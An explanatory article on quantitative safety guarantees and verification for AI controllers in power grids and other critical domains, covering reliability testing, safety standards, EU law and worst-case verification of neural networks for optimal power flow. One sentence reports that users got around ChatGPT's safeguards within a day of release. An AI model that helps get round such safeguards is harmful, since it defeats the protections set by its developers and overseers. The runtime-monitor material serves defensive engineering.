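# Quantitative safety guarantees for AI decision support and autonomous control in power grids, supply chains and clinical trials

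## What a quantitative safety guarantee is

A quantitative safety guarantee is a stated upper limit on the severity or probability of a harmful outcome, with an argument that others can check and a list of the assumptions behind it. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power work to such limits, which standards set as maximum failure rates. Most AI systems have no comparable guarantee. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites jet engines and nuclear reactors as the precedent to aim for, but says that the methods available at the time could not give strong assurance about the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

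Power grids, supply chains and clinical trials are narrower domains that engineers and statisticians already describe with equations, and the harms are easy to name. On a power grid, harm means a blackout or damaged equipment. In a supply chain, it means medicines or parts are missing when someone needs them. In a clinical trial, it means injured patients or a false conclusion about whether a treatment works. Safeguarded AI, a UK research programme, set out to supply guarantees in sectors like these.

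Theory has greatly improved safety before. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while bridges now fail at a rate below 0.4% per decade. The paper credits this improvement to a deeper understanding of civil engineering.

### The parts of a guarantee

An AI controller can decide how much power each generator feeds into the grid. Every line has a rating, the power in megawatts (MW) that it can carry safely. A guarantee might be that, for any demand within a given range, the controller won't load a line more than 2 MW above its rating.

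The range of demand is the operating domain, the set of inputs and conditions the guarantee is meant to cover. The limit of 2 MW is the specification, the formal statement of which behaviour counts as safe. The network equations used to calculate the load on a line from the demand make up the world model, the mathematical description of the process and its surroundings. A verifier checks whether the controller meets the specification in the world model for every demand in the domain.

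A simple example shows how one check can cover infinitely many cases. Suppose demand lies between 150 and 210 MW, and the controller always sends 48% of it down a line rated at 100 MW. The flow rises with demand, so it is highest at 210 MW, where it reaches 100.8 MW and overloads the line by 0.8 MW. That single calculation gives the maximum flow for the whole range. With a neural network, checking the top of the range is not enough, because the output can rise and fall as demand increases and the worst case can be anywhere in the range. Most of the verification work goes into ruling out the places where it might be.

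Dalrymple and colleagues build their definition of "guaranteed safe AI" from these parts. A guaranteed safe AI system is one with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce together, under three conditions:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
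- The world model covers all future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification, and where feasible it errs on the side of caution.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A model of line flows may be adequate for a specification about overloads, but it is inadequate for one about blackouts if it leaves out what happens to neighbouring lines when one line disconnects.

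In the formal version, a policy π is the AI system's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. It returns a set because the modeller may not know the probabilities, and the verifier must allow for every distribution in the set. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set. For the grid controller, ψ(π, m) could be the probability that no overload exceeds 2 MW, and the permissible set could be all values from 0.999999 to 1.

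A verifier may also produce a certificate, a mathematical object that proves the property and is easier to check than to find. In the toy case, the certificate is the number 210 and the fact that flow rises with demand. Finding a certificate for a real system may take a lot of computing, perhaps by another AI system, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof. A regulator who trusts that code doesn't have to trust or even understand the program that found the proof. The regulator still has to judge whether the world model and the specification are the right ones, because no proof can establish that.

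### Worst-case, probabilistic and statistical bounds

A worst-case bound, such as the one in the 2 MW sentence, holds for every input in a stated set. A probabilistic bound limits the probability of harm under a stated source of randomness. For example, if errors in the demand forecast follow a specified distribution, the chance of an overload on any given day is at most one in 100,000. A statistical bound comes from data, so it has a confidence level, which is how often the procedure that produced it would give a true bound if repeated.

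*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives a standard example of a statistical guarantee. If a protection system handles 4,602 test demands without a failure, one can claim with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, because a system with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would pass that many tests only about 1% of the time. The claim assumes that each type of demand turns up as often in the tests as it would in operation, and that whoever judges the results recognises every failure.

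Which bound to seek depends on which assumptions one can safely make. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting of researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, describes worst-case guarantees as the strongest and the hardest to obtain, because verification tools work poorly on large systems. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible, but they can miss rare events, and they break down when new data differ statistically from the data behind the guarantee (distribution shift). The participants also worried that designers who exaggerate the worst case may produce systems so cautious that they become less safe. A grid controller designed this way might cut off customers to avoid an overload that would never have happened.

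A test score is not one of these bounds. Suppose a controller chooses correctly in 99.5% of 10,000 test cases. The 50 errors may all fall on the coldest evenings of the year, when the grid has the least spare capacity. An overload of 3 MW lowers the score as much as one of 300 MW, and the score doesn't cover cases outside the test. If the test cases were a random sample of real operating conditions, one can use the score to say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.64%. Bounding harm also requires working out how errors lead to harm.

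Deliberate attempts to break a system have a similar weakness, since failing to find faults does not show that there are none. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand. They also consider a car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, which might suggest that it probably fails less than once per million miles. However, a car that fails once per million miles on average would pass the same test 37% of the time. The conclusion may also stop being true later, for instance if human drivers get used to self-driving cars and drive more aggressively around them.

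### Decision support and autonomous control

In decision support, the AI system recommends an action that a person or another system then takes. In autonomous control, the system's outputs act on the process without a person approving each one. The same neural network can serve in either role, but the role changes what a guarantee has to bound.

With decision support, harm depends on the recommendation and on what the recipient does with it. The simplest approach is to assume that the recipient follows every recommendation and to bound the resulting harm, so that the proof doesn't rely on human judgement. An analysis that counts on the operator to catch some of the errors needs evidence of how many they catch, including at the end of a night shift. Operators can also cause a blackout by rejecting good advice or acting on it too late. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model list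 a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier establish safety for all of them, which avoids having to predict what each person will do.

Under autonomous control, each output changes the process that supplies the next input. Small errors can build up, so the bound has to cover a whole run rather than a single action. Control engineers usually define a safe set of states, such as all combinations of voltages within their limits, and prove that a system starting in the set never leaves it.

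Switching the AI system off may itself be dangerous, because a power grid or a self-driving car on a motorway still needs a controller. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore call for monitoring during operation and a trustworthy backup. A runtime monitor checks states or proposed actions and can block or replace an action. When it rejects the AI system's action, a simpler, already trusted backup controller takes over. The guarantee must also cover this handover, which means the monitor must react early enough for the backup controller to bring the process to a safe state.

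### When the model is wrong

Every guarantee so far holds relative to a world model, and the world model may be wrong. The consequence fits in a short inequality.

Let H be the event that harm occurs during some stated period. Let V be the event that the model is valid, in the broad sense that everything the proof relies on is true: the equations are accurate enough, the inputs stay inside the operating domain, the specification captures the harm in question, and the verifier has no bug that matters. Probability theory then gives

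P(H) = P(H | V) × P(V) + P(H | not V) × P(not V).

The proof supplies a limit ε on P(H | V), the probability of harm while the model is valid. Let δ be a limit on P(not V), the probability that the model is not valid. The two remaining factors, P(V) and P(H | not V), are probabilities and cannot exceed 1. Therefore

P(H) ≤ ε + δ.

Suppose a proof has ε = 0.000001, or one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the model is not valid, so δ = 0.01. The total, ε + δ, is 0.010001, or about 1%. Making the proof a thousand times stronger, with ε at one in a billion, would reduce the total to 0.010000001, which is still about 1%. Halving δ instead would reduce it to about 0.5%.

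Bishop and colleagues derive a marginally tighter form, ε + δ − εδ, by assuming the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with an expert's claim. Under those beliefs, the system fails every time if the claim is false. The total therefore cannot fall below δ, however small ε is. For example, an expert who claims that the true failure rate is below one in 10,000 demands would need 99.91% confidence in that claim to use one in 1,000 as a conservative figure.

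A δ of 1% may be fair even to careful work. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines evidence on how often apparently sound scientific arguments contain serious flaws. It cites an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny that the top journals get. Retraction catches only some serious flaws, so the true rate should be higher, though the paper acknowledges that the hard sciences may do better than applied fields. It sorts flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because of an error of model, in which its designers neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) lists sources of doubt closer to software practice: whether the data are complete,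 whether the model's assumptions hold, whether the program that implements the model is correct, and whether people have applied it properly.

The problem gets worse the longer an autonomous controller runs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a policy with a proof of safety over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps in a year. If p is one in 100,000, the assured probability of a safe year is only about 35%, so a value of δ means little without a stated period.

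The inequality may be too harsh, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm. Ord and colleagues allow for this in an example where a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They give the report's argument a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The total chance is just over one in a million, which is far below δ but still a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is hard to justify, however, because it concerns a situation that the analysis has by definition failed to describe.

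Engineering can provide part of the justification. A runtime monitor that detects when demand leaves the operating domain, combined with a backup controller, lowers the probability of harm when the main model fails, as long as the same mistake does not also disable the monitor and backup. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion lowers δ itself.

A record of safe operation can also lower the failure probability that an expert can safely use, sometimes quickly. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. On that belief alone, the expert can safely use a failure probability of 0.0105. After 50 demands without a failure, this falls to 0.00057, because a system bad enough to justify the higher figure would very likely have failed by then. The 50 demands must be representative of future ones, and someone must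 have been able to confirm that none of them was a failure.

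## The failure rates that standards require and what testing can show

The amount of safe operation needed as evidence depends on the failure rate that a system has to meet. In industry, that rate usually comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and computer-based safety systems. The standard grades safety functions, such as shutting down a turbine before it spins too fast, by safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that works continuously or is needed more than once a year, the level sets a range for dangerous failures per hour. For other functions, it sets a range for the probability of failing when needed.

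| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, gives the upper limit for SIL 2 as one dangerous failure per million hours, or one per 100 demands. The limit applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the valve or switch, so a neural network within that function can account for only some of the permitted failures.

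Civil aviation has a stricter limit, which requires catastrophic failures of a critical aircraft system to occur less than once per billion hours of operation (10⁻⁹ per hour). According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, a system that just meets this limit has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, they don't consider the limit unreasonable. They also cite a limit of 10⁻¹² per hour for a processor used in urban trains. For clinical trials, medicines regulators limit false positives per trial rather than failures per hour.

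### Why software faults get different treatment

The aviation figure excludes software faults, as Littlewood and Strigini note. A manufacturer can measure how quickly its relays wear out by running thousands of them, but a programming mistake is in every copy of the program from the start and causes the same failure whenever the input that triggers it occurs. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (TR 5469, 2024) calls such failures systematic, meaning that they follow deterministically from a cause and that only a change to something like the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures can remove them. By this definition a neural network's mistakes are usually systematic too, because once training has fixed its weights, it gives the same wrong answer to the same input at every site.

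We can speak of a failure rate for software because its inputs arrive more or less at random. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, model a program that receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with probability p. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is roughly 1 − exp(−Kpt). This approximation is also the formula for a component that breaks down at a constant rate of Kp per hour.

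The hard part is determining p. A mechanical engineer can calculate the load on a part and make the part stronger than it needs to be. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software fails on unusual combinations of events and usually has no comparable load on which to base a safety margin.

Under IEC 61508, engineers calculate a failure rate for the hardware and follow prescribed development practices for the software, which are stricter at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). ABB, a supplier of industrial control systems, tells its customers that a SIL claim needs both the calculated failure rate and evidence about the system's architecture and resistance to systematic failures.

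Aircraft software went through a similar process under the guidance document DO-178B. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) unkindly paraphrase the document's position as follows: a very low failure probability is required, but nobody can prove it, so some other, insufficient method of certification will do. They also find it astonishing that engineers who rely on IEC 61508 still can't agree on what following its practices shows about the failure rate. In their view, good practice is evidence that a program may have no faults at all, which is a different claim from saying that its failure rate is below some limit.

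### How long a test has to run

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability that it gets through T hours without a failure is exp(−rT). For 95% confidence that the rate is below r, this has to come down to 5%, by the same reasoning as in Bishop and colleagues' example of 4,602 test demands:

exp(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

For the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹, the required test time T is 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. For 10⁻⁷, the upper limit of SIL 3, T is 30 million hours, which takes about 3,400 years at one site or 3.4 years at 1,000 sites. The upper limit of SIL 1 still takes 34 years at one site. These times assume no failures, and a single failure raises T from 3/r to about 4.7/r.

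Test hours from 1,000 sites can be added together only if every site runs the same software and the sites operate under different conditions. A cold spell that covers the whole country puts all 1,000 controllers in much the same situation, so they may all pass or fail together. Testing at live sites also exposes customers to the risk that the test is supposed to rule out. A controller with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would fail three times on average during those 30 million hours.

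Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion by a slightly different calculation. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, removing faults cut a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. Extending the trend, they estimate that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aviation-style target. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining faults rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

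They also give a rule of thumb for an assessor who starts with no opinion about the system. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is 50%. A thousand hours without a failure is therefore reason to expect roughly another thousand, far fewer than a billion.

Software can still be highly reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly kept to three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But that evidence came from many copies in use, so it wasn't available to anyone deciding whether to install the first one. Some readers took the 1993 paper to set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini rejected that reading in 2011 because the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay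 for.

### Using what is known before the test

The 3/r rule doesn't use what an engineer knows about the system before testing. Bayesian inference can combine that knowledge with the test results, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and few experts could defend one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, the method Bishop and colleagues used to obtain their pessimistic figures. It needs only a partial statement from the expert, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and assumes the least favourable distribution that fits that statement.

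A small example shows how much this can save. An expert has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most r/10, and wants 95% confidence that it is at most r. The least favourable distribution puts probability θ at exactly r/10 and the remaining 1 − θ just above r, because a bad system is hardest to detect when it only just misses the limit. After T hours without a failure, the odds in favour of the claim are

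θ/(1 − θ) × exp(0.9rT),

and they have to reach 19 to 1. With θ at 90%, T is about 0.83/r, or a little over a quarter of the usual 3/r. For a rate of 10⁻⁷ that reduces the test from 3,400 years to about 950. For ten years of testing to be enough, θ would have to be 94.96% at the start, so the ten years would add only 0.04 percentage points.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that high prior confidence could make the testing of a self-driving car feasible. It does in the example, but nearly all of the final confidence then comes from the prior and very little from the tests. Someone has to justify that prior, and a developer's track record gives only limited support. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor with no initial opinion who has seen a development method succeed n times out of n should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes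 give 92%, and this assumes that all ten products reached the required reliability, which is rarely known.

A formal proof could provide more assurance than testing. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of no such problems at the time. By 2011 the tools had improved, but they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without that record, it is hard to say how much confidence a proof should add.

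Machine learning makes it harder to start with high confidence in the software. An expert can assign some probability that a simple shutdown program has no faults, and a program with no faults stays safe however long it runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out assuming that self-driving cars' software could be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning to do a complex task.

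### When the system changes

All these calculations assume that the system in use is the one that passed the test. Even an ordinary repair breaks this assumption. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair may introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the system. The only way they see to regain confidence is another long run without failures.

Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour across all inputs at once. ISO/IEC note that training data added to address one risk can weaken the protection against another, and that developers can't test each protection separately. Suppose an operator retrains a controller every month and runs it at 1,000 sites. Each version collects about 730,000 hours of operation before the next one replaces it. If no failures occur, those hours support a failure rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is low enough for SIL 1 but not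 SIL 2.

Some newer methods carry evidence over from the old version of a system to the new one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises conservative Bayesian results that do this by assuming the change was an improvement. That assumption is plausible for a small repair to ordinary code, but a better average score doesn't establish it for a retrained network.

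The same paper describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company releases vehicles in stages and uses the safe operation of the first ones to support stronger claims about later operation. This limits harm while evidence is scarce, but it doesn't shorten the total running time a given claim needs.

### Faster tests and simulated emergencies

Tests can run faster than the real process. Butler and Finelli show that the expected time to find a failure depends on how many inputs the system receives per hour and how long each takes to test. Their target is a one in a billion chance of failure in ten hours. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time is more than a million years for a flight control system that receives ten inputs per second, but 1.3 years for a system that receives one input per day. By the same formula, a grid controller that acts every five minutes would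 take about 380 years to test on one computer, or less than five months on 1,000 computers.

Power dispatch and stock ordering are therefore much better suited to this kind of testing than flight control. However, Butler and Finelli call their figures optimistic because slower systems usually do more computing per input, and testers also need a way to judge whether each answer was right. Faster computers have since helped with the first difficulty. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that very long simulated tests had become feasible, but questioned the simulator and the program that judges the answers. For example, even a billion simulated hours can't show how a system handles ice on power lines if the simulator doesn't model ice.

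Another way to save time is to simulate mostly the dangerous situations. Suppose a severe grid disturbance occurs in one hour out of 100,000, and the controller's failure rate has to stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour. If failures happen only during disturbances, the controller can fail in at most one disturbance out of 100. About 300 simulated disturbances without a failure would show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, while ordinary operation would take 30 million hours without a failure to show the same. ISO/IEC similarly recommend giving rare, high-impact events a larger share of the test data than they have in reality.

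This reduction in testing depends on knowing how often disturbances happen. If they are ten times more frequent than the engineers think, the failure rate is ten times higher too. The 300 tests also have to be a fair sample of real disturbances. The tests provide no evidence about the other 99,999 hours, so showing that the controller hardly ever fails during them requires another method, perhaps a proof that covers normal operation.

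### Redundancy

If no practical test can show that one program is reliable enough, engineers can have separate teams write three versions and use the majority output. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail on one execution in a million. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two versions fail on the same execution is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one execution per second, the system fails about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Testing each version to a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million executions without a failure, or 35 days. If the failures are not independent, the probability that the system fails in a given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

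In an experiment that Butler and Finelli report, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs to test whether the versions failed independently. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

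Separately written versions of a program can fail together more often than independence would imply, partly because programmers make the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this can happen even when the teams have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, so two versions would both fail on one in a million if their failures were independent. Because the failures all fall on the hard inputs, both versions fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

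Testing may not reveal that software versions fail together more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli note that if each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours, a test could run for 100 years and probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Redundancy is still worth having. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that it can improve reliability somewhat over a single version. For AI systems, ISO/IEC recommend using different teams, training data, labelling rules and hardware. Different training data may matter most on a power grid, since networks trained on the same operating records all lack examples of any storm missing from those records.

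*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a two-channel design for which multiplying probabilities is easier to defend. One channel is complex and known to fail sometimes, while the other is simple enough that it may have no faults. The probability that both fail on a demand is at most the probability that the complex channel fails multiplied by the probability that the simple one has a fault. Whether the simple channel has a fault is settled before any demand arrives, so this bound doesn't depend on which inputs are hard. An assessor still has to estimate both probabilities, and a misunderstanding of the process could make both estimates too low. An AI controller would be the complex channel, and adding a simple runtime monitor as the other channel can reduce the reliability that the AI component has to show.

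### What standards and law ask of AI

The main safety standards were not written for learned systems. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) found that current functional safety standards did not recommend AI and that no technical document set concrete requirements for making machine learning comply with them. In 2024 ISO/IEC reported that mature standards still did not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbade it.

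TR 5469 sorts AI in safety systems by use and by type of technology. Level A1 covers AI that can make automatic decisions inside a safety function. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the safety function must activate. At level D, engineers have isolated the AI so that it can't affect the safety function.

The technology falls into one of three classes:

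- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology under existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can fill the gap.
- Class III: no known methods can reduce the risk sufficiently.

Deep learning models usually belong in Class II or III. For Class III technology, the report offers a suitable set of requirements only at level D, where isolation makes the existing standards sufficient.

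TR 5469 contains no numerical limit for the AI component. It tells developers to derive acceptable failure rates from the target for the whole system, and to set the amount of test data from those rates and a chosen confidence level. It also states that statistical evaluation gives no hard upper bound on an AI system's error rate. A developer can obtain a confidence interval, provided the test data resemble the data the system will receive in operation. Nemko, a certification company, describes the report as guidance rather than mandatory requirements.

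A specification that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to follow. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a new project in May 2024. The German standards body, DIN, lists a national edition as planned, with work starting in February 2025. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project record, the scope covers processes, methods, techniques and architectures for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards. Any limit on the failure rate would presumably come from those standards.

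The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, keep technical documentation and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and its instructions must state how accurate it is.

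The EU AI Act comes closest to setting a numerical bound in Article 9, which requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, but the Act does not specify their values or a confidence level. A provider could therefore meet a threshold for average accuracy without bounding the probability of a blackout. For critical infrastructure, the provider also does the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body checks its choice of threshold beforehand.

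These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for infrastructure systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by EU product-safety law.

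## Neural networks that set generator output on a power grid

For some neural networks, a program can calculate the worst output that any input in a stated range could produce, whereas testing can only estimate how often an AI system fails. Since 2020, power engineers have used this method on neural networks that calculate how much power each generator on a grid should produce.

Grid operators set generator output using a calculation called optimal power flow, which looks for the cheapest outputs that meet demand and keep every line, voltage and generator within its limits. Suppose a town can buy power from three stations. Station A is the cheapest, but its line to the town can carry only 40 MW. Station B costs more, can generate up to 50 MW and also has a 40 MW line. Station C is in the town itself and is the most expensive. The cheapest plan takes the first 40 MW of demand from A, the next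 40 MW from B and the rest from C.

On a real grid the lines form loops, and power spreads over all of them according to physical laws, so the operator can't pick its route. Engineers represent the grid as a set of buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The simpler version of the problem, DC optimal power flow, assumes that voltage magnitudes stay constant. It calculates the flow on the line between buses i and j as

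f = b(θᵢ − θⱼ),

where b is a property of the line and θ is the voltage angle, which measures how far the alternating voltage at a bus runs ahead of the others. The power entering each bus has to equal the power leaving it. All these relations are linear, so standard software reliably finds the cheapest plan.

The AC version also works out the voltages and the reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work but still takes up capacity on the lines. If v₁ and i₁ are the real parts of a bus's voltage and current, and v₂ and i₂ the imaginary parts, the active power p and reactive power q that the bus feeds into the grid are

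p = v₁i₁ + v₂i₂ and q = v₂i₁ − v₁i₂.

Power is the product of voltage and current, and the currents depend on the voltages, so doubling every voltage quadruples the power. Such products make the problem non-convex, so a solver can return a plan that is cheaper than all similar plans but not the cheapest overall.

Wind and solar output is uncertain, so operators want to solve the problem for many scenarios in near real time. Giraud, Nellikath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, report that a conventional solver took 0.18 seconds on a test grid with 57 buses and 3.34 seconds on one with 793. That is fast enough for one decision every five minutes, but 10,000 scenarios on the larger grid would take more than nine hours on one computer. A surrogate, a neural network trained to imitate the solver, was up to 60,000 times faster and could solve them in about a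 second. However, the structure of an ordinary network does not guarantee that its plans respect the limits.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the networks in this field use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The best plan for station B at demand d is

ReLU(d − 40) − ReLU(d − 80),

which is already a neural network with two neurons. Suppose d lies between 0 and 100 MW and we want to prove that the network never asks B for more than its generator limit of 50 MW. The true maximum is 40 MW, which B reaches at a demand of 80 MW and holds from there on.

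Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to look for a proof, computes the range of each neuron separately. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 60 and the second's between 0 and 20, so their difference is at most 60 − 0 = 60 MW. This bound is above the limit, but it is a false alarm, because the first neuron reaches 60 only when demand is 100 MW, and the second is then at 20. The method produces this false alarm because it doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same demand d.

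### One binary variable per neuron

A mixed-integer program keeps track of that connection. It is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and commercial software for such problems is mature. For a neuron with input x between l and u and output z, we add a variable s that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ us, z ≤ x − l(1 − s).

If s is 0, the constraints force z to be 0 and x to be at most 0. If s is 1, they force z to equal x. The value of s sets the neuron's mode, and everything else is linear.

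For station B there are four combinations of modes. With both neurons off, demand is at most 40 MW and the output is 0. With only the first neuron on, demand is between 40 and 80 MW and the output is at most 40 MW. With both on, the output is exactly 40 MW. The fourth combination, with only the second neuron on, is impossible because demand would have to be both below 40 MW and above 80 MW. This proves that the maximum output is 40 MW.

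A network with 150 neurons has about 10⁴⁵ combinations, so the software has to rule out large groups at once. For each group, it lets s take fractions such as 0.6, which gives an ordinary linear problem whose maximum is at least as high as the true one. The software drops the whole group if that maximum is lower than a violation it has already found. For station B, the linear problem has a maximum of 48 MW, which is enough to prove that the 50 MW limit holds.

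### Worst cases in the DC version

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) introduced this method for optimal power flow in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*. They trained networks with three layers of 50 neurons on seven test grids with 9 to 300 buses, and let each load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each grid they solved 100,000 examples, using 80% for training and the rest for testing. On the test examples, the networks' generator outputs were off by an average of less than 1% of the generators' range.

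On the 118-bus grid, which has a maximum load of 4,242 MW, the networks could exceed a generator's limits by 998 MW in the worst case, while the largest such violation in the 100,000 examples was 149 MW. Across the seven grids, the worst generator violation was between 1.1 and 7.7 times the largest one in the examples. The largest relative gap was for line limits on the 118-bus grid, where the worst overload was 511 MW, compared with at most 16 MW in the examples. The program ruled out violations in only one result, proving that no demand in the domain could overload a line on the 57-bus grid.

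Random examples miss these worst inputs, which Venzke and colleagues found at the edges of the domain. With 99 loads, as on the 118-bus grid, a random example has a 1 in 10⁹⁹ chance of putting every load in the outermost tenth of its range.

In 18 of 35 trained networks, the worst generator violation was at the slack generator, which makes up any difference between the predicted generation and demand. This keeps the plan in balance, but it also means the errors of all the other generators add up at the slack generator.

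One remedy is to train the network on a wider range of demand than it will face in use. When the researchers checked the same networks only for loads between 68% and 92% of maximum, every worst case on three of the grids fell to less than a fifth of its earlier size. Extending the training range upwards is harder because, above 100% of maximum load, the grids often had no plan that met all the limits, and therefore no correct answer to train on.

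On a laptop, the checks took an average of 3.4 minutes to narrow the range of each neuron and 1.4 minutes to find the worst generator and line violations. Bounding how far a plan could be from the cheapest one took longer, because the program also has to include the conditions for an optimal plan. That calculation didn't finish within three hours for the 162-bus and 300-bus grids.

To reach that speed, Venzke and colleagues removed binary variables by treating a neuron as permanently on or off if it had been so in every training and test example, which applied to more than half of the neurons. A demand outside those examples might still switch one of these neurons. The program would then handle that demand incorrectly, so the true worst case could be higher than the reported one. A strict proof would fix a neuron only after showing that no input in the domain can switch it.

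### Linear bounds and splitting

Mixed-integer programs slow down as networks grow, and the products in the AC equations slow them further. The verifier α,β-CROWN instead replaces each neuron with straight lines that bound it from above and below, which is somewhat less accurate but much faster. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain the method in detail in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

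If a neuron's input x can be negative or positive, with l < 0 < u, then

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the curve. For station B, the first neuron's input runs from −40 to 60, so its output is at most 0.6d. The second neuron's output is at least α(d − 80). Together these give

output ≤ 0.6d − α(d − 80).

With α = 0, the bound reaches 60 MW at d = 100, no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 0.6, the terms in d cancel, so the bound is 48 MW at every demand. The relaxed mixed-integer program gave the same bound, but this calculation does not require solving a program. The "α" in the verifier's name refers to choosing good values of α for all the neurons.

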